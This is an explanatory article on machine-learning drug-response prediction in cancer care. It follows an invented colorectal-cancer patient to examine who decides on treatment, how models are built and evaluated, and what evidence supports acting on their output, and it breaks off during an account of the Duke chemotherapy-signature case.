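# Human oversight of machine-learning drug-response predictions in cancer care

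## What a drug-response prediction is and who decides on treatment

A drug-response prediction is a computer model's estimate of how a particular tumour will respond to a drug or combination of drugs. The model works from measurements of the tumour, such as its genes, its appearance under the microscope or the behaviour of its cells in a dish. These predictions are part of precision oncology, in which doctors choose cancer treatment based on the measured features of the individual tumour as well as its site and stage. The prediction is usually advice to a doctor, who decides on treatment, often after hearing from a panel of specialists.

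The simplest precision oncology matches one feature, called a marker, to one drug. For example, breast cancers that make too much of the protein HER2 tend to respond to drugs aimed at HER2. Many drugs have no such marker. In *Discovery of predictive biomarkers for cancer therapy through computational approaches*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues report that only 38.9% of the 573 cancer-drug approvals the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) granted between 2000 and 2022 were for a population defined by a marker. This lack of markers is one reason for building models that combine many features. Wang and colleagues add that only a few markers discovered by computation have so far reached clinical use or are on their way there.

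### An invented patient

Mrs Dunne, an invented patient, is 63 and has colorectal cancer that has spread to her liver. Two rounds of standard chemotherapy have failed, the first based on oxaliplatin and the second on irinotecan. A laboratory has sequenced her tumour and found a KRAS mutation for which no drug is approved in colorectal cancer. It found no other alterations that would point to a matched drug.

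Only 15 to 20% of patients with metastatic colorectal cancer have the usual targetable markers (Hoyek, Pirozzi and colleagues, 2026, *Multikinase Inhibitors in Refractory Metastatic Colorectal Cancer*). Most of the others receive one or more of three FDA-approved treatments, all of which have modest effects.

| Treatment | Trial and comparison | Median survival (months) | A common side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
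| Regorafenib | CORRECT, against placebo | 6.4 vs 5.0 | Hand-foot skin reaction, 47% |
| Trifluridine/tipiracil with bevacizumab | SUNLIGHT, against trifluridine/tipiracil alone | 10.8 vs 7.5 | Low white-cell count, 62% |
| Fruquintinib | FRESCO-2, against placebo | 7.4 vs 4.8 | High blood pressure, 37% |

The figures in the survival column don't show which option is best, because the trials enrolled different patients (those in FRESCO-2 had already had a median of at least four treatments) and no trial has compared the three options head to head. The best order for giving them is also unsettled. In one Italian study, patients who took regorafenib before trifluridine/tipiracil lived a median of 14.9 months, against 13 months for the reverse order, but doctors chose the order rather than assigning it at random. Hoyek and colleagues conclude that doctors must choose case by case, weighing other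 illnesses, earlier side effects, general fitness, age, the patient's preferences and cost.

A prediction might fill this kind of gap. Mrs Dunne's hospital has a model, also fictional, that uses her tumour's mutations and gene activity to estimate the chance that each treatment will control the cancer for four months. The estimates are 48% for fruquintinib, 41% for trifluridine/tipiracil with bevacizumab, and 30% for regorafenib.

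Her medical record contains two facts that the model does not use. Her white-cell count fell dangerously low during chemotherapy, which is a reason against giving her trifluridine/tipiracil. Her blood pressure rose when she took bevacizumab, which is a reason against giving it again and a warning about fruquintinib. She would rather take tablets at home than come in for infusions.

### From biopsy to prescription

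The prediction for Mrs Dunne depends on the work of several people, most of whom never meet her. A pathologist examines the biopsy, confirms that the growth in her liver is colorectal cancer, and judges whether the sample holds enough tumour cells to sequence. If it holds too few, the laboratory can miss a mutation, and the model will then make its prediction from an inaccurate genetic profile of her tumour.

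The laboratory director is responsible for whether the sequencing test works as it should, whether this run met its quality limits, and what the signed report states. The laboratory's raw product is a variant file (VCF), a standard file that lists where the DNA differs from a reference sequence. Sometimes the case goes back to the pathologist because of the molecular results. This has happened in MASTER, a German programme that profiles rare cancers and incurable cancers in unusually young patients. Teleanu, Schneider and colleagues report in *Celebrating Ulrik Ringborg* that molecular results prompted a second look at the diagnosis in about 3% of more than 3,000 cases, and that expert review upheld up to 90% of the changes. Half of the re-examined cases had first been diagnosed as sarcomas and a fifth as cancers of unknown origin, so Mrs Dunne's diagnosis is less likely to be questioned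 in this way.

Long before the biopsy, the software developer chose the patients or cell samples from which the model learned and the outcome that the score stands for, here four months without progression. It also wrote the statement of intended use, which describes what the product is for. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, says in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) that such a statement should include the disease, the patient population, the users, the setting, any contraindications, and an explanation of how the software's inputs and outputs fit into the clinical workflow. Much of the product's legal status depends on this statement.

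The results then go to a molecular tumour board, a panel of oncologists, pathologists, geneticists and others that interprets a tumour's molecular results and recommends treatment. MASTER's boards meet twice a week. ESMO Daily Reporter's *An ESMO roadmap for implementing molecular tumour boards* describes such panels as critical support for clinical decisions, but says hospitals do not run them in a standard way. A board often has no matched treatment to offer. The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) recommends that 25% of patients receive a therapy guided by the board, with a minimum of 10% and an optimum of 33%, according to CancerNetwork's *ESMO Develops Molecular Tumor Boards Guidelines to Standardize Practice*.

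The board advises the treating oncologist, who prescribes the treatment. She knows about Mrs Dunne's white cells and blood pressure, sets the dose, and will see her when the side effects start. Mrs Dunne consented to the biopsy and the sequencing. She can accept the oncologist's proposal, ask for another of the three treatments, or decline them all and choose care that only relieves symptoms.

### What a prediction has to show

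To help Mrs Dunne, the ranking has to predict which treatment is likely to work best for her, not just how well she is likely to do. Oncologists distinguish between prognostic and predictive biomarkers. A prognostic biomarker shows how a patient is likely to fare whichever treatment is given. For example, patterns of chemical tags on the DNA predict overall survival in juvenile myelomonocytic leukaemia, a rare childhood cancer. A predictive biomarker shows who benefits from one treatment rather than another. *Predictive Biomarker* (2016), a reference entry by the US FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, gives the example of BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutations, which identify women with ovarian cancer who are likely to respond to drugs called PARP inhibitors. Predictive biomarkers can also identify patients for whom a drug is a poor choice, such as those with squamous lung cancer, who are likely to do worse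 on pemetrexed than on other standard chemotherapy.

A made-up example shows how easily prognostic and predictive markers can be confused. Suppose that 60% of patients with a marker survive a year on a new drug, against 40% of patients without it. If the figures on the old drug are also 60% and 40%, the new drug has added nothing in either group, and the marker is purely prognostic. If the old drug's figure is 40% in both groups, the new drug has added 20 percentage points for patients with the marker and none for the others, and the marker is predictive. The new drug's figures are the same in both cases. For this reason, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group warns in *Understanding Prognostic versus Predictive Biomarkers* (2016) that studies of treated patients alone generally cannot separate the two kinds, and asks for a comparison of treatment with control in patients with and without the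 marker. It allows exceptions where early evidence is overwhelming. Developers of vemurafenib, a melanoma drug that blocks the mutated BRAF protein, ran their definitive trials only in patients with the mutation.

A model trained only on patients who took fruquintinib can have the same problem, because it may have learned to recognise slow-growing tumours. Mrs Dunne's 48% could then be accurate but useless for choosing a drug, because she would do about as well on the other two. Ranking the drugs requires evidence that compares each one with the specific alternatives.

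Even a predictive marker may not change the choice of treatment. If a new drug helps patients with the marker a lot and patients without it a little, both groups should usually take it, unless side effects or cost outweigh the smaller benefit. The marker helps doctors choose a treatment when the better drug differs between the groups.

The second gap is between response and benefit. In cancer trials, "response" usually means that the tumour shrank by a set amount. Adagrasib with cetuximab, a combination for colorectal tumours with the KRAS G12C mutation, won accelerated approval from the FDA in June 2024 based on a 34% response rate in a trial with no comparison group. The larger KRYSTAL-10 trial then randomly assigned 461 patients to the combination or to chemotherapy. OncLive's *FDA Withdraws Indication for Adagrasib Plus Cetuximab in Previously Treated, KRAS G12C–Mutated mCRC* (2026) reports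 that tumours responded in 47% of patients on the combination and 16% on chemotherapy, yet median survival was 21.6 months on the combination and 21.7 on chemotherapy. The FDA removed the indication on September 1, 2026. The trial did not prove the treatments equal, because the estimated risk of death was 17% lower with the combination, with a margin of error from 33% lower to 3% higher. But a model that predicted tumour shrinkage perfectly would have ranked the combination far above chemotherapy, and the survival data do not support so large a difference.

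Boards track such differences with evidence tiers, which grade how strongly clinical studies support matching a tumour feature to a drug. ESMO's version is the ESMO Scale for Clinical Actionability of molecular Targets (ESCAT). Its top tier is for matches that have improved outcomes in clinical trials, and lower tiers include matches based on results in other cancers or on laboratory work alone. The BRAF V600E mutation in colorectal cancer belongs in the top tier because a randomised trial found longer survival with a matched drug combination. The ESMO Precision Medicine Working Group used the scale in *Recommendations for the use of next-generation sequencing (NGS) for patients with advanced cancer in 2024*, which advises routine sequencing of advanced colorectal tumours. ESCAT grades the link between an alteration and a drug. It has no tier for a score that a model computes from many features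 together, so the board receives Mrs Dunne's 48% without a grade.

### Informing, recommending and determining

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations for a decision about a patient. One cancer example is a program that shortlists open trials for a patient with a rare mutation, and Mrs Dunne's ranking is another. Nittas, Ormond and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 experts for *Realizing the promise of machine learning in precision oncology*, and the experts often described the technology's clinical role as assistive rather than prescriptive. The interviews date from 2022, and only one of the 17 held a clinical post at the time, so they show what people in the field intended more than what happens on wards.

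"Assistive" covers a lot of ground. An output can play three roles in a treatment decision:

- It **informs** when it is one fact among others. Mrs Dunne's oncologist might see only the 48% for fruquintinib, printed beside the blood counts and scans.
- It **recommends** when it puts the options in order. The ranked list does this, and its top line becomes the choice that anyone who disagrees has to argue against.
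- It **determines** when the result decides who may receive a drug. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) approved sotorasib with panitumumab for colorectal cancer, but only for tumours in which an FDA-approved test finds the KRAS G12C mutation. On the same day it approved a test kit for the purpose as a companion diagnostic, meaning a test that regulators treat as essential to the safe and effective use of a particular drug. Mrs Dunne's tumour lacks the mutation, and so the approval does not cover her.

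Regulators have used a similar division for more than a decade. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) distinguishes software that informs clinical management, software that drives it by guiding the next test or treatment, and software whose output is used to treat or diagnose immediately or soon after. It combines this role with the seriousness of the illness to give four categories of impact, from I to IV. Incurable cancer counts as a critical condition, so a product for patients like Mrs Dunne would fall in category II if it informs, III if it drives and IV if it treats or diagnoses. Her ranked list best fits the description of software that drives clinical management.

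The category depends on what the developer states the product is for. IMDRF also lists factors that affect patient safety in use, including how far users rely on the output and whether they can detect an erroneous one. These two factors do not directly determine the category, though the definition of a critical condition does allow for time pressure that leaves a user little chance to reflect. In the 2025 document, an output is non-autonomous if a user considers it when making a decision, and supervised if it can affect care without anyone's approval while a user watches and can step in. These terms likewise describe the product's design and cannot guarantee that a user actually considers the output.

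Suppose Mrs Dunne's board has four minutes for her case. Nobody present can tell which features made the model rank fruquintinib first, whether the developer tested the model on patients who had already failed two treatments, or whether the model took her blood pressure into account. The board accepts the top-ranked drug, as it did for the last thirty patients, and the oncologist, who has no better information, writes the prescription. The software has in practice determined the treatment, although formally it only made a recommendation and a doctor decided. It has done so without the trial evidence that regulators expect of a test that decides who gets a drug.

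A signature is therefore weak evidence that a person made the decision. To catch a wrong ranking before Mrs Dunne takes the first tablet, what would she, the oncologist and the board need to know about the 48%, and what would they need the time and authority to do?

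## How models turn tumour data into a predicted response

Mrs Dunne's 48% is the output of a mathematical function. Drug-response models take in two lists of numbers, one describing the tumour and one describing the drug, and return a single number for the response:

M(tumour features, drug features) = predicted response

Branson, Cutillas and Bessant (2025), in *Understanding the sources of performance in deep drug response models*, define the task this way for cancer cells grown in the laboratory, and the same form applies to patients. The tumour features are usually gene activity, mutations and the number of copies of each gene. The drug features may be a code for the drug's chemical structure or a list of the proteins it acts on. A developer fits the model by adjusting the function M until its outputs are close to responses that laboratories or clinics have already measured. For Mrs Dunne,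 the software keeps the tumour features the same and runs M once for each of the three treatments.

Some models cover only one drug and need no drug features. Firoozbakht, Yousefi and Schwikowski (2021), in *An overview of machine learning methods for monotherapy drug response prediction*, call these single-drug models. Multi-drug models also learn from responses to other drugs, and some can in principle predict the response to a drug that nobody has tested on any sample.

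### What counts as a response

Laboratory screens expose cells to a drug at a series of doses and record how many survive at each. The IC50 is the concentration that halves the cells' growth or survival, so a low IC50 indicates a sensitive sample. The area under the dose-response curve (AUC) summarises the response across the whole range of doses. *Benchmarking community drug response prediction models* (Partin, Vasanthakumari and colleagues, 2026) scales it from 0 to 1, with lower values for stronger responses. Two drugs can have the same IC50 but different AUCs if one kills nearly every cell at high doses and the other leaves a third of them alive.

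In patients, the usual measures of response are tumour shrinkage and the time until the cancer progresses or the patient dies. Under RECIST, the standard rules for measuring solid tumours on scans, doctors classify the result as complete response, partial response (the summed diameters shrink by at least 30%), stable disease or progressive disease. Time to progression runs from the start of treatment until the tumour grows or spreads, while progression-free survival ends at progression or death, whichever comes first. Wang and colleagues suggest that response rate may suit models for targeted drugs, but for most immunotherapies they prefer measures such as progression-free or overall survival, because these treatments can help a patient for a long time without shrinking the tumour much.

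A lower IC50 for one drug than for another does not mean that the first drug would work better in a patient, because different drugs work at different concentrations. Bernett, Iversen and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval* and add that screens of cancer cells do not measure harm to healthy tissue. Even a perfect prediction of cell survival would therefore not be enough to recommend a treatment.

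### Models trained on cell-line screens

Cell lines are cancer cells that keep dividing in the laboratory. Drug screens on cell lines are by far the largest source of training data, because researchers can test hundreds of drugs on the same line, which would be impossible in a patient. Two of the best-known public screens are Genomics of Drug Sensitivity in Cancer (GDSC) and the Cancer Cell Line Encyclopedia (CCLE). Firoozbakht and colleagues list 518 drugs and 988 cell lines for GDSC, and 24 drugs and 504 cell lines for CCLE.

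A recent model of this kind is NeurixAI, which Keyl, Keyl and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neural interaction explainable AI predicts drug response across cancers*. They trained it on another screen, PRISM, with 476 cell lines and 1,135 drugs. It makes a prediction in three steps:

1. One neural network condenses the activity of 19,193 genes in the cell line into 1,000 numbers.
2. A second network condenses a description of the drug into another 1,000 numbers. The description covers the drug's identity, its chemical structure and how closely its known targets match those of other drugs.
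3. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The sum is the predicted response.

Before training, Keyl and colleagues rescaled the responses to each drug so they had an average of zero and the same spread. Otherwise the model could have scored well just by learning which drugs are toxic to most cells. They then tested the model on cell lines it had not been trained on. For 526 of the 1,135 drugs (46%), the rank correlation between predicted and measured response was above 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ranking. The share was 60% for both targeted drugs and chemotherapies. On data from a separate screen at the Sanger Institute, it was 51%.

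A correlation of 0.2 is a low threshold, and the average squared error gives a better sense of NeurixAI's accuracy. Its error was 0.92, while a model that predicted the drug's average for every cell line would have scored about 1 because of the rescaling. NeurixAI outperformed the simpler regression models that Keyl and colleagues fitted. It did much better for some drugs than for others, and its highest correlation was 0.64, for poziotinib.

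### Models trained on treated patients

Developers can also fit a model directly to patient data, linking measurements taken before treatment to what happened afterwards. Mrs Dunne's model must have gone through a stage like this, because experiments on cells in a dish cannot measure an outcome such as four months without progression.

Some of the simplest models based on patient data are already in clinical use. Wang and colleagues give the examples of MammaPrint, which combines the activity of 70 genes in a regression formula, and Oncotype DX, which also uses regression. Both sort patients with breast cancer by risk of recurrence and help doctors decide who can safely avoid chemotherapy.

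Yesil Science's *AI fails to predict pancreatic cancer drug choice* (2026) describes MULTIPL, a model for metastatic pancreatic cancer. Researchers trained it on clinical records, scanned pathology slides, whole-genome sequences and gene activity from 268 patients in the COMPASS study. They tested it on the 160 patients of PASS-01, a trial that randomly assigned patients to one of two chemotherapy regimens. MULTIPL's concordance index for overall survival was 0.595, meaning it correctly ranked the survival of about six in ten pairs of patients, compared with five in ten by chance. Patients it classed as high risk died at 1.62 times the rate of those it classed as low risk. Yesil Science calls MULTIPL an excellent prognostic tool, which seems generous given its concordance index, although no other marker in the comparison did better.

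### Models that read pathology slides

Nearly every cancer patient has a stained tissue slide, so a model that uses slides could predict response without sequencing. Wang and colleagues describe ENLIGHT-DeepPT, in which neural networks first estimate the tumour's gene activity from the scanned slide, and a second model then predicts the response from that estimate. In five groups of patients, covering four cancer types and six treatments, the response rate among predicted responders was 39.5% higher than the baseline rate.

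Other models predict response directly from images. One predicts how triple-negative breast cancers will respond to chemotherapy given before surgery, and scored 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Models can also use slides to estimate a known marker. Wang and colleagues cite one that looks for microsatellite instability, a DNA-repair fault that helps doctors decide who should have immunotherapy. On the same scale, it scored 0.97 for tumours that surgeons had removed whole, but 0.86 to 0.92 for biopsies. That difference matters for patients like Mrs Dunne, whose pathologist sees only a biopsy of her liver tumour. Estimating a marker is easier than predicting response, because the marker is a property of the tissue on the slide, whereas response also depends on the drug, the dose and the rest of the patient's body.

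### Tests on the patient's own living cells

The laboratory can also test drugs on the patient's own tumour cells. It often grows them as organoids, which are small three-dimensional clusters that resemble the original tissue more closely than a flat layer of cells does. In these tests, machine learning mainly helps to measure how the cells have already responded.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Machine Learning–Powered Platform Enables Single-Organoid Drug Response Profiling* (2026) describes a protocol from the University of California, Los Angeles. A printer lays down the cells in squares of gel about 70 micrometres thick on a 96-well plate. Once organoids have formed, the researchers add the drugs and photograph the plate about every ten minutes. The microscope measures how much the organoids delay the light passing through them, and the software calculates their dry mass from this delay, without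 any dye. One neural network outlines each organoid, a tracking program follows it from image to image, and a classifier discards out-of-focus organoids. An organoid that keeps gaining mass after treatment is resisting the drug.

The results come about a week after the organoids are established, which may be soon enough for a treatment decision. The researchers demonstrated the protocol on two breast cancer cell lines and one patient's sarcoma. This showed that it can measure organoids, but did not show that the measurements predict how patients fare. The researchers also warn that the image models may need retraining for organoids that look different from the breast cancer ones used in training. Colorectal organoids from Mrs Dunne's liver might be different enough to need this. Wang and colleagues report that testing drugs on patients' cells has so far shown the most promise in blood cancers,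 partly because the tests are easier to develop for them.

### How a model can score well without using the tumour

The published accuracy of models trained on cell lines is often very high. One reason is that a response in a screen has several components, and the easiest to predict is of no use for personalising treatment:

response = effect of the drug on cells in general + general fragility of this cell line + particular match between the two + measurement error

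The best drug can differ from one tumour to another only because of how particular drugs act on particular tumours. Suppose drug A halves the growth of most cell lines at around 0.01 micromolar, and drug B does so at around 10 micromolar. If a model predicts 0.01 for every test of drug A and 10 for every test of drug B, its predictions will correlate very highly with the measurements, because the gap between the drugs is much larger than the differences between cell lines, but they will be the same for every patient.

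Bernett and colleagues measured how well averages alone predict drug response in CTRPv2, the largest of the public screens they used. They scored predictions by R², the share of the variation that a model explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the overall average. Guessing each drug's average gave an R² of 0.675. Adding each cell line's average raised it to 0.736, without any information about genes or chemistry.

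Whether a test exposes this problem depends on how developers split the data. If they split the drug-cell pairs at random, the same cell lines and drugs appear in both training and test data, and the model can score well by reproducing averages from the training data. Holding out whole cell lines is closer to the clinic, because a new patient's tumour is never in the training data. Holding out all lines from one tissue tests whether the model works on another kind of cancer, and holding out drugs tests whether it works on new drugs. Even with whole cell lines held out, the model can still use drug averages, so Bernett and colleagues subtracted the averages before scoring.

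In the tests below, all models are predicting IC50. A random forest is an older method that averages the results of many decision trees.

| Test | Simple method (R²) | Deep-learning models (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Branson and colleagues: new cell lines, scored within each cell line | Drug average, 0.64 | GraphDRP 0.60, tCNNS 0.61, DeepTTA 0.74 |
| Branson and colleagues: new cell lines, scored within each drug | Drug average, −0.01 | GraphDRP −0.26, tCNNS −0.21, DeepTTA 0.25 |
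| Bernett and colleagues: new cell lines, averages subtracted | Random forest, 0.19 | DIPK 0.11 |
| Bernett and colleagues: new drugs | Averages only, about 0 | All about 0 |

Branson and colleagues point out that scoring within each cell line mimics choosing one drug for a new patient, which is Mrs Dunne's situation. On that test, the drug average beat two of the three published models because the same drugs tend to rank highest in every cell line. A model that gives every patient the same ranking could therefore get an impressive score on the task her board cares about, and a developer could report it. Scoring within each drug removes this advantage, and on that test only DeepTTA kept a useful signal.

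Researchers at the University of Bern and IBM Research found the same problem with a simpler test, described in *Overcoming limitations in current measures of drug response*. Their models seemed to predict accurately how pancreatic cancer organoids would respond to drugs. Suspicious of these results, they replaced all the gene-activity values with zeros, and the predictions stayed almost as accurate or even improved. After they rescaled the responses to each drug, as Keyl and colleagues did, simple models for individual drugs could learn from gene activity, but the neural networks meant to cover any drug still failed.

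Some cell lines die more easily than others in general, and this can mislead in a similar way. Heo (2026), in *Training distribution determines the ceiling of drug-blind cancer sensitivity prediction*, predicted how cell lines in the training data would respond to drugs that were not in it. Ranking the lines by this general fragility gave an average within-drug correlation of 0.645. Adding the drug's chemical structure raised this to 0.646, and so did adding random numbers.

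The data may still contain a more specific signal. When Heo trained only on drugs with the same mechanism, the correlation rose from 0.425 to 0.799 for seven drugs that block EGFR, a growth-signal receptor, and from 0.427 to 0.723 for eleven drugs that act on a related pathway. Heo argues that training on all drugs at once obscures the features that matter for only a few. Branson and colleagues replaced the IC50 with a simple label, sensitive or resistant, and found that chemical structure then improved the predictions. But IC50 values don't fall into two natural groups, so the cut-off is often subjective.

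Some published scores are also too high because test data leaked into the model's development. Heo cites an audit that found leakage in 23 of 32 methods. The code for PASO, a prominent model, kept whichever version scored best on the test data, and the published correlation of 0.745 closely matched the best of ten test rounds. By Heo's figures, a fair average would have been about 0.51.

*Paper published in Nature Communications*, the announcement by the research group BIONETS of the study by Bernett and colleagues, mentions over 100 modelling papers in 2025 and adds that "we found none that actually works". That claim goes further than the study, which tested only three published models alongside its own baselines. Bernett and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found the best settings for the deep-learning models. Their results do show that developers should have to prove a more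 complex model beats a drug average and a well-tuned random forest before anyone takes it seriously.

### From one screen to another

A model that has learned something general about cancer cells should still work on another laboratory's measurements. Partin and colleagues trained seven models on each of five screens and tested them on the other four. When the training and test data came from the same screen, the models' average R² ranged from 0.63 to 0.79. UNO was the most accurate at 0.785, and LightGBM, a conventional method based on decision trees, nearly matched it at 0.765. After training on CTRPv2, UNO scored 0.63 on CCLE and 0.44 on gCSI, a small Genentech screen. When it was trained on gCSI and tested on CTRPv2, it scored −1.41, far worse than guessing the average response. No model was best on every transfer between screens.

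The direction of transfer matters because about 75% of gCSI's 16 drugs are in CTRPv2, but only about 2% of CTRPv2's drugs are in gCSI. Across all pairs of screens, UNO's accuracy rose with the share of test drugs that were also in the training screen (rank correlation 0.95). Partin and colleagues split their data at random and did not subtract drug averages, so in some of the successful transfers the model may have learned little more than which drugs are potent.

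The screens also disagree. Heo compared two rounds of GDSC and found that their measurements of the same nine drugs had an average correlation of 0.754, with a range from 0.57 to 0.93. A model trained on one round therefore can't be expected to predict the other perfectly. One cause is that screens count living cells differently. The first round of GDSC used a fluorescent dye, whereas other screens measure ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. Researchers have argued for years about whether GDSC and CCLE are consistent. Firoozbakht and colleagues report that gCSI, which Genentech set up partly to settle the matter, supported the view that the two agree when interpreted in a particular way.

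Bernett and colleagues separated the effect of the drug tests from the effect of the genetic data. They trained models on CTRPv2 and tested them on two screens that used the same molecular profiles of the cells, so only the drug measurements differed systematically. Accuracy still fell considerably, even after they refitted all the dose-response curves by the same method.

### From the dish to the patient

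Accuracy fell even further when Bernett and colleagues applied their models to cells taken from leukaemia patients and to breast tumours grown in mice. Predicting a patient's response is harder still. The patient's liver and kidneys change how much of the drug reaches the tumour, the tumour contains several populations of cells that may respond differently, and immune cells and blood vessels surround it. A dish of cancer cells has none of these features, so it cannot show the benefit of a drug that works by stimulating the immune system, or the main effect of fruquintinib or bevacizumab, which block the growth of the blood vessels that feed a tumour. Cell-line data are therefore close to irrelevant for two of Mrs Dunne's three options.

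Tissue of origin matters even for predictions about cell lines grown in the laboratory. When Bernett and colleagues tested their random forest on tissues excluded from training, its correlation after subtracting the averages fell from 0.43 to 0.29. Part of its performance on new cell lines had come from identifying their cancer type. A board would want to know how many colorectal tumours were in the training data, and whether they came from patients who had already had two treatments.

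Training on patients avoids these gaps but leaves far fewer examples. Each patient takes one treatment at a time, so nobody can observe how the same cancer would have responded to another drug. Wang and colleagues estimate that conventional machine learning needs hundreds to thousands of samples and deep learning needs thousands to millions; MULTIPL had 268. The CTRPv2 screen contains roughly 400,000 dose-response curves, but they come from only 886 cell lines and 545 compounds, so the effective number of examples for predicting a new tumour's response is in the hundreds.

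Developers can enlarge a patient dataset by adding people with other cancers or people who took related drugs. Ballester and Carmona (2021) warn in *Artificial intelligence for the next generation of precision oncology* that this makes the dataset larger but less relevant. Mrs Dunne's model might have been trained on data from many people with colorectal cancer but only a few who took fruquintinib, and the 48% figure doesn't show whether it was.

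### What a "responder" call is worth

The share of a model's predicted responders who actually respond depends on how common responders are. If they are rare, even a model that correctly identifies 80% of patients who will respond (a sensitivity of 0.8) and 80% of those who won't (a specificity of 0.8) can be wrong about most of the patients it predicts will respond.

| Among 1,000 patients | If 10% respond | If 40% respond |
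|---|---|---|
| Responders correctly called responders | 80 | 320 |
| Non-responders wrongly called responders | 180 | 120 |
| "Responder" calls that are right | 80 of 260 (31%) | 320 of 440 (73%) |
| "Non-responder" calls that are wrong | 20 of 740 (3%) | 80 of 560 (14%) |

The model is the same in both columns. When responders are rare, the 20% of non-responders whom it misjudges outnumber the responders it finds. With p as the proportion of patients who respond, the share of "responder" calls that are right is:

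(sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Developers often test models on patients who are fitter and have had less treatment than those who later need the prediction. A model tested on a group in which 40% of patients responded could be used in a clinic where only 10% do, and the doctors there might still trust its predictions as if the 73% rate applied. A percentage such as Mrs Dunne's 48% can be wrong for the same reason. If the model learned from patients whose cancers were easier to control than hers, 48% is probably too high, and the figures for the other two treatments may be too.

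The harm from an error also differs between the rows. A patient wrongly predicted to respond is exposed to side effects without benefit, while one wrongly predicted not to respond may miss a drug that would have worked. The second error becomes more common as response rates rise.

### How a prognostic score can pass for a drug-response predictor

Another weakness of sensitivity and specificity is that a score can do well on both without containing any information about the drug. For example, developers might build a score from 200 patients who all took a new drug, with half scoring high and half low. "Response" means no progression at four months, as it does for Mrs Dunne. These patients could then be compared with 200 similar patients whom a trial randomly assigned to go without the drug.

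| No progression at four months | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Without the drug | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Difference | 10 percentage points | 10 percentage points |

The score picks out slow-growing cancers, so it "predicts response" about equally well whether or not patients take the drug. The top row alone doesn't show this, because it covers only treated patients. Among them, high scorers are twice as likely to respond, and the score has a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 64%. Among untreated patients, the sensitivity is 71% and the specificity 62%. The drug helps high and low scorers by the same amount, so the score is no reason to treat one group and not the other.

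How easily this happens depends on the measure of response. Slow-growing tumours go a long time without progression even when untreated, so models trained on time to progression are especially prone to it. Tumours rarely shrink without treatment, so shrinkage is a safer target. However, some tumours shrink on almost any chemotherapy, just as some cell lines die easily whatever the drug. To rule that out, researchers have to compare the drug with another active treatment.

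PASS-01 made such a comparison possible for MULTIPL because the trial randomly assigned patients to gemcitabine with nab-paclitaxel or to modified FOLFIRINOX. Yesil Science reports that in the main test, neither MULTIPL nor any rival marker significantly predicted which patients would gain more progression-free survival from one regimen than from the other. In the overall survival results, however, patients for whom MULTIPL recommended gemcitabine with nab-paclitaxel died at about half the rate on that regimen as on the other (a hazard ratio of 0.47, with a margin of error from 0.28 to 0.82). Patients for whom it recommended modified FOLFIRINOX survived about equally well on either regimen, so these results give no reason to choose modified FOLFIRINOX on MULTIPL's advice.

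## What clinical studies show about acting on predictions

The random assignment in PASS-01 allowed a fair check of MULTIPL's advice but could not show whether patients do better when their doctors follow it. Mrs Dunne's oncologist would want to know what kind of study supports the 48%, because a study that checks advice may not test whether following it helps patients.

### The ladder of evidence

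| Kind of study | What researchers do | What a good result establishes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective fit | Fit a model to past patients and score it on the same dataset | The data contain a pattern linked to outcome | Whether the pattern holds anywhere else |
| External validation | Run the finished model on patients from other hospitals or years | The score ranks patients correctly beyond its source | Whether it predicts benefit from a drug or only prognosis |
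| Reanalysis of a randomised trial | Apply the finished model to data or stored samples from a trial that assigned treatment by chance | The treatment helps high and low scorers to different degrees | Whether care improves when doctors have the score |
| Prospective single-arm study | Treat a group of new patients on the tool's advice | Results arrive in time, doctors can follow them, and some patients respond | How the same patients would have fared without the tool |
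| Randomised trial of using the tool | Assign patients by chance to care with or without it | Using the tool changes outcomes | Which part of the process made the difference |

*Evolution of Translational Omics* (Institute of Medicine, 2012) explains why a model's fit to past data is weak evidence that it works. Molecular tests often measure far more features than there are patients in the dataset, so some features will match the outcome by chance. A model built on those features overfits, meaning that it fits the original samples well but fails on new ones. The report recommends that developers lock the model before validating it, by recording every computational step and then changing nothing. A developer who adjusts the cut-off after seeing the validation results is using the validation patients as training data.

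Reanalysing a randomised trial can show whether a score is predictive or only prognostic. The key statistic is the interaction, which compares the treatment's effect in high scorers with its effect in low scorers. In the previous section's invented example, the drug added 10 percentage points in both groups, so there was no interaction. For choosing between two drugs, a good reanalysis is often stronger evidence than a single-arm study, even though the latter is prospective and ranks higher on the ladder.

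A randomised trial of the tool itself needs many patients, because the tool can help only those whose treatment it changes. Suppose a ranking changes the drug for 30 patients in every 100 and raises the share of those patients who avoid progression by 10 percentage points. The two arms of the trial will then differ by only 3 points, and detecting that difference takes about eleven times as many patients as detecting a 10-point one. This is one reason such trials are uncommon.

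### Chemotherapy signatures at Duke University

Between 2007 and 2010, doctors at Duke University chose chemotherapy for trial patients using cell-line models that did not work. The models came from Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues, who in 2006 published gene-activity signatures for seven common chemotherapy drugs. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, describe the method in three steps:

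1. From a public panel of cell lines called the NCI60, choose the lines most sensitive and most resistant to a drug.
2. Find the genes whose activity differs most between the two groups.
3. Build a model from those genes and apply it to a patient's tumour.

A magazine named the approach one of the top six genetics stories of 2006, and by August 2009 more than 200 papers had cited it. Follow-up papers reported signatures for more drugs and a validation in breast cancer patients from a European randomised trial. The validation paper suggested that using the predictions might have raised the response rate from 44% to 70%.

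Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, examined the method because colleagues there wanted to use it. The published descriptions gave too little detail to follow, so Baggerly and Coombes inferred from the posted data and figures what the Duke team must have done.

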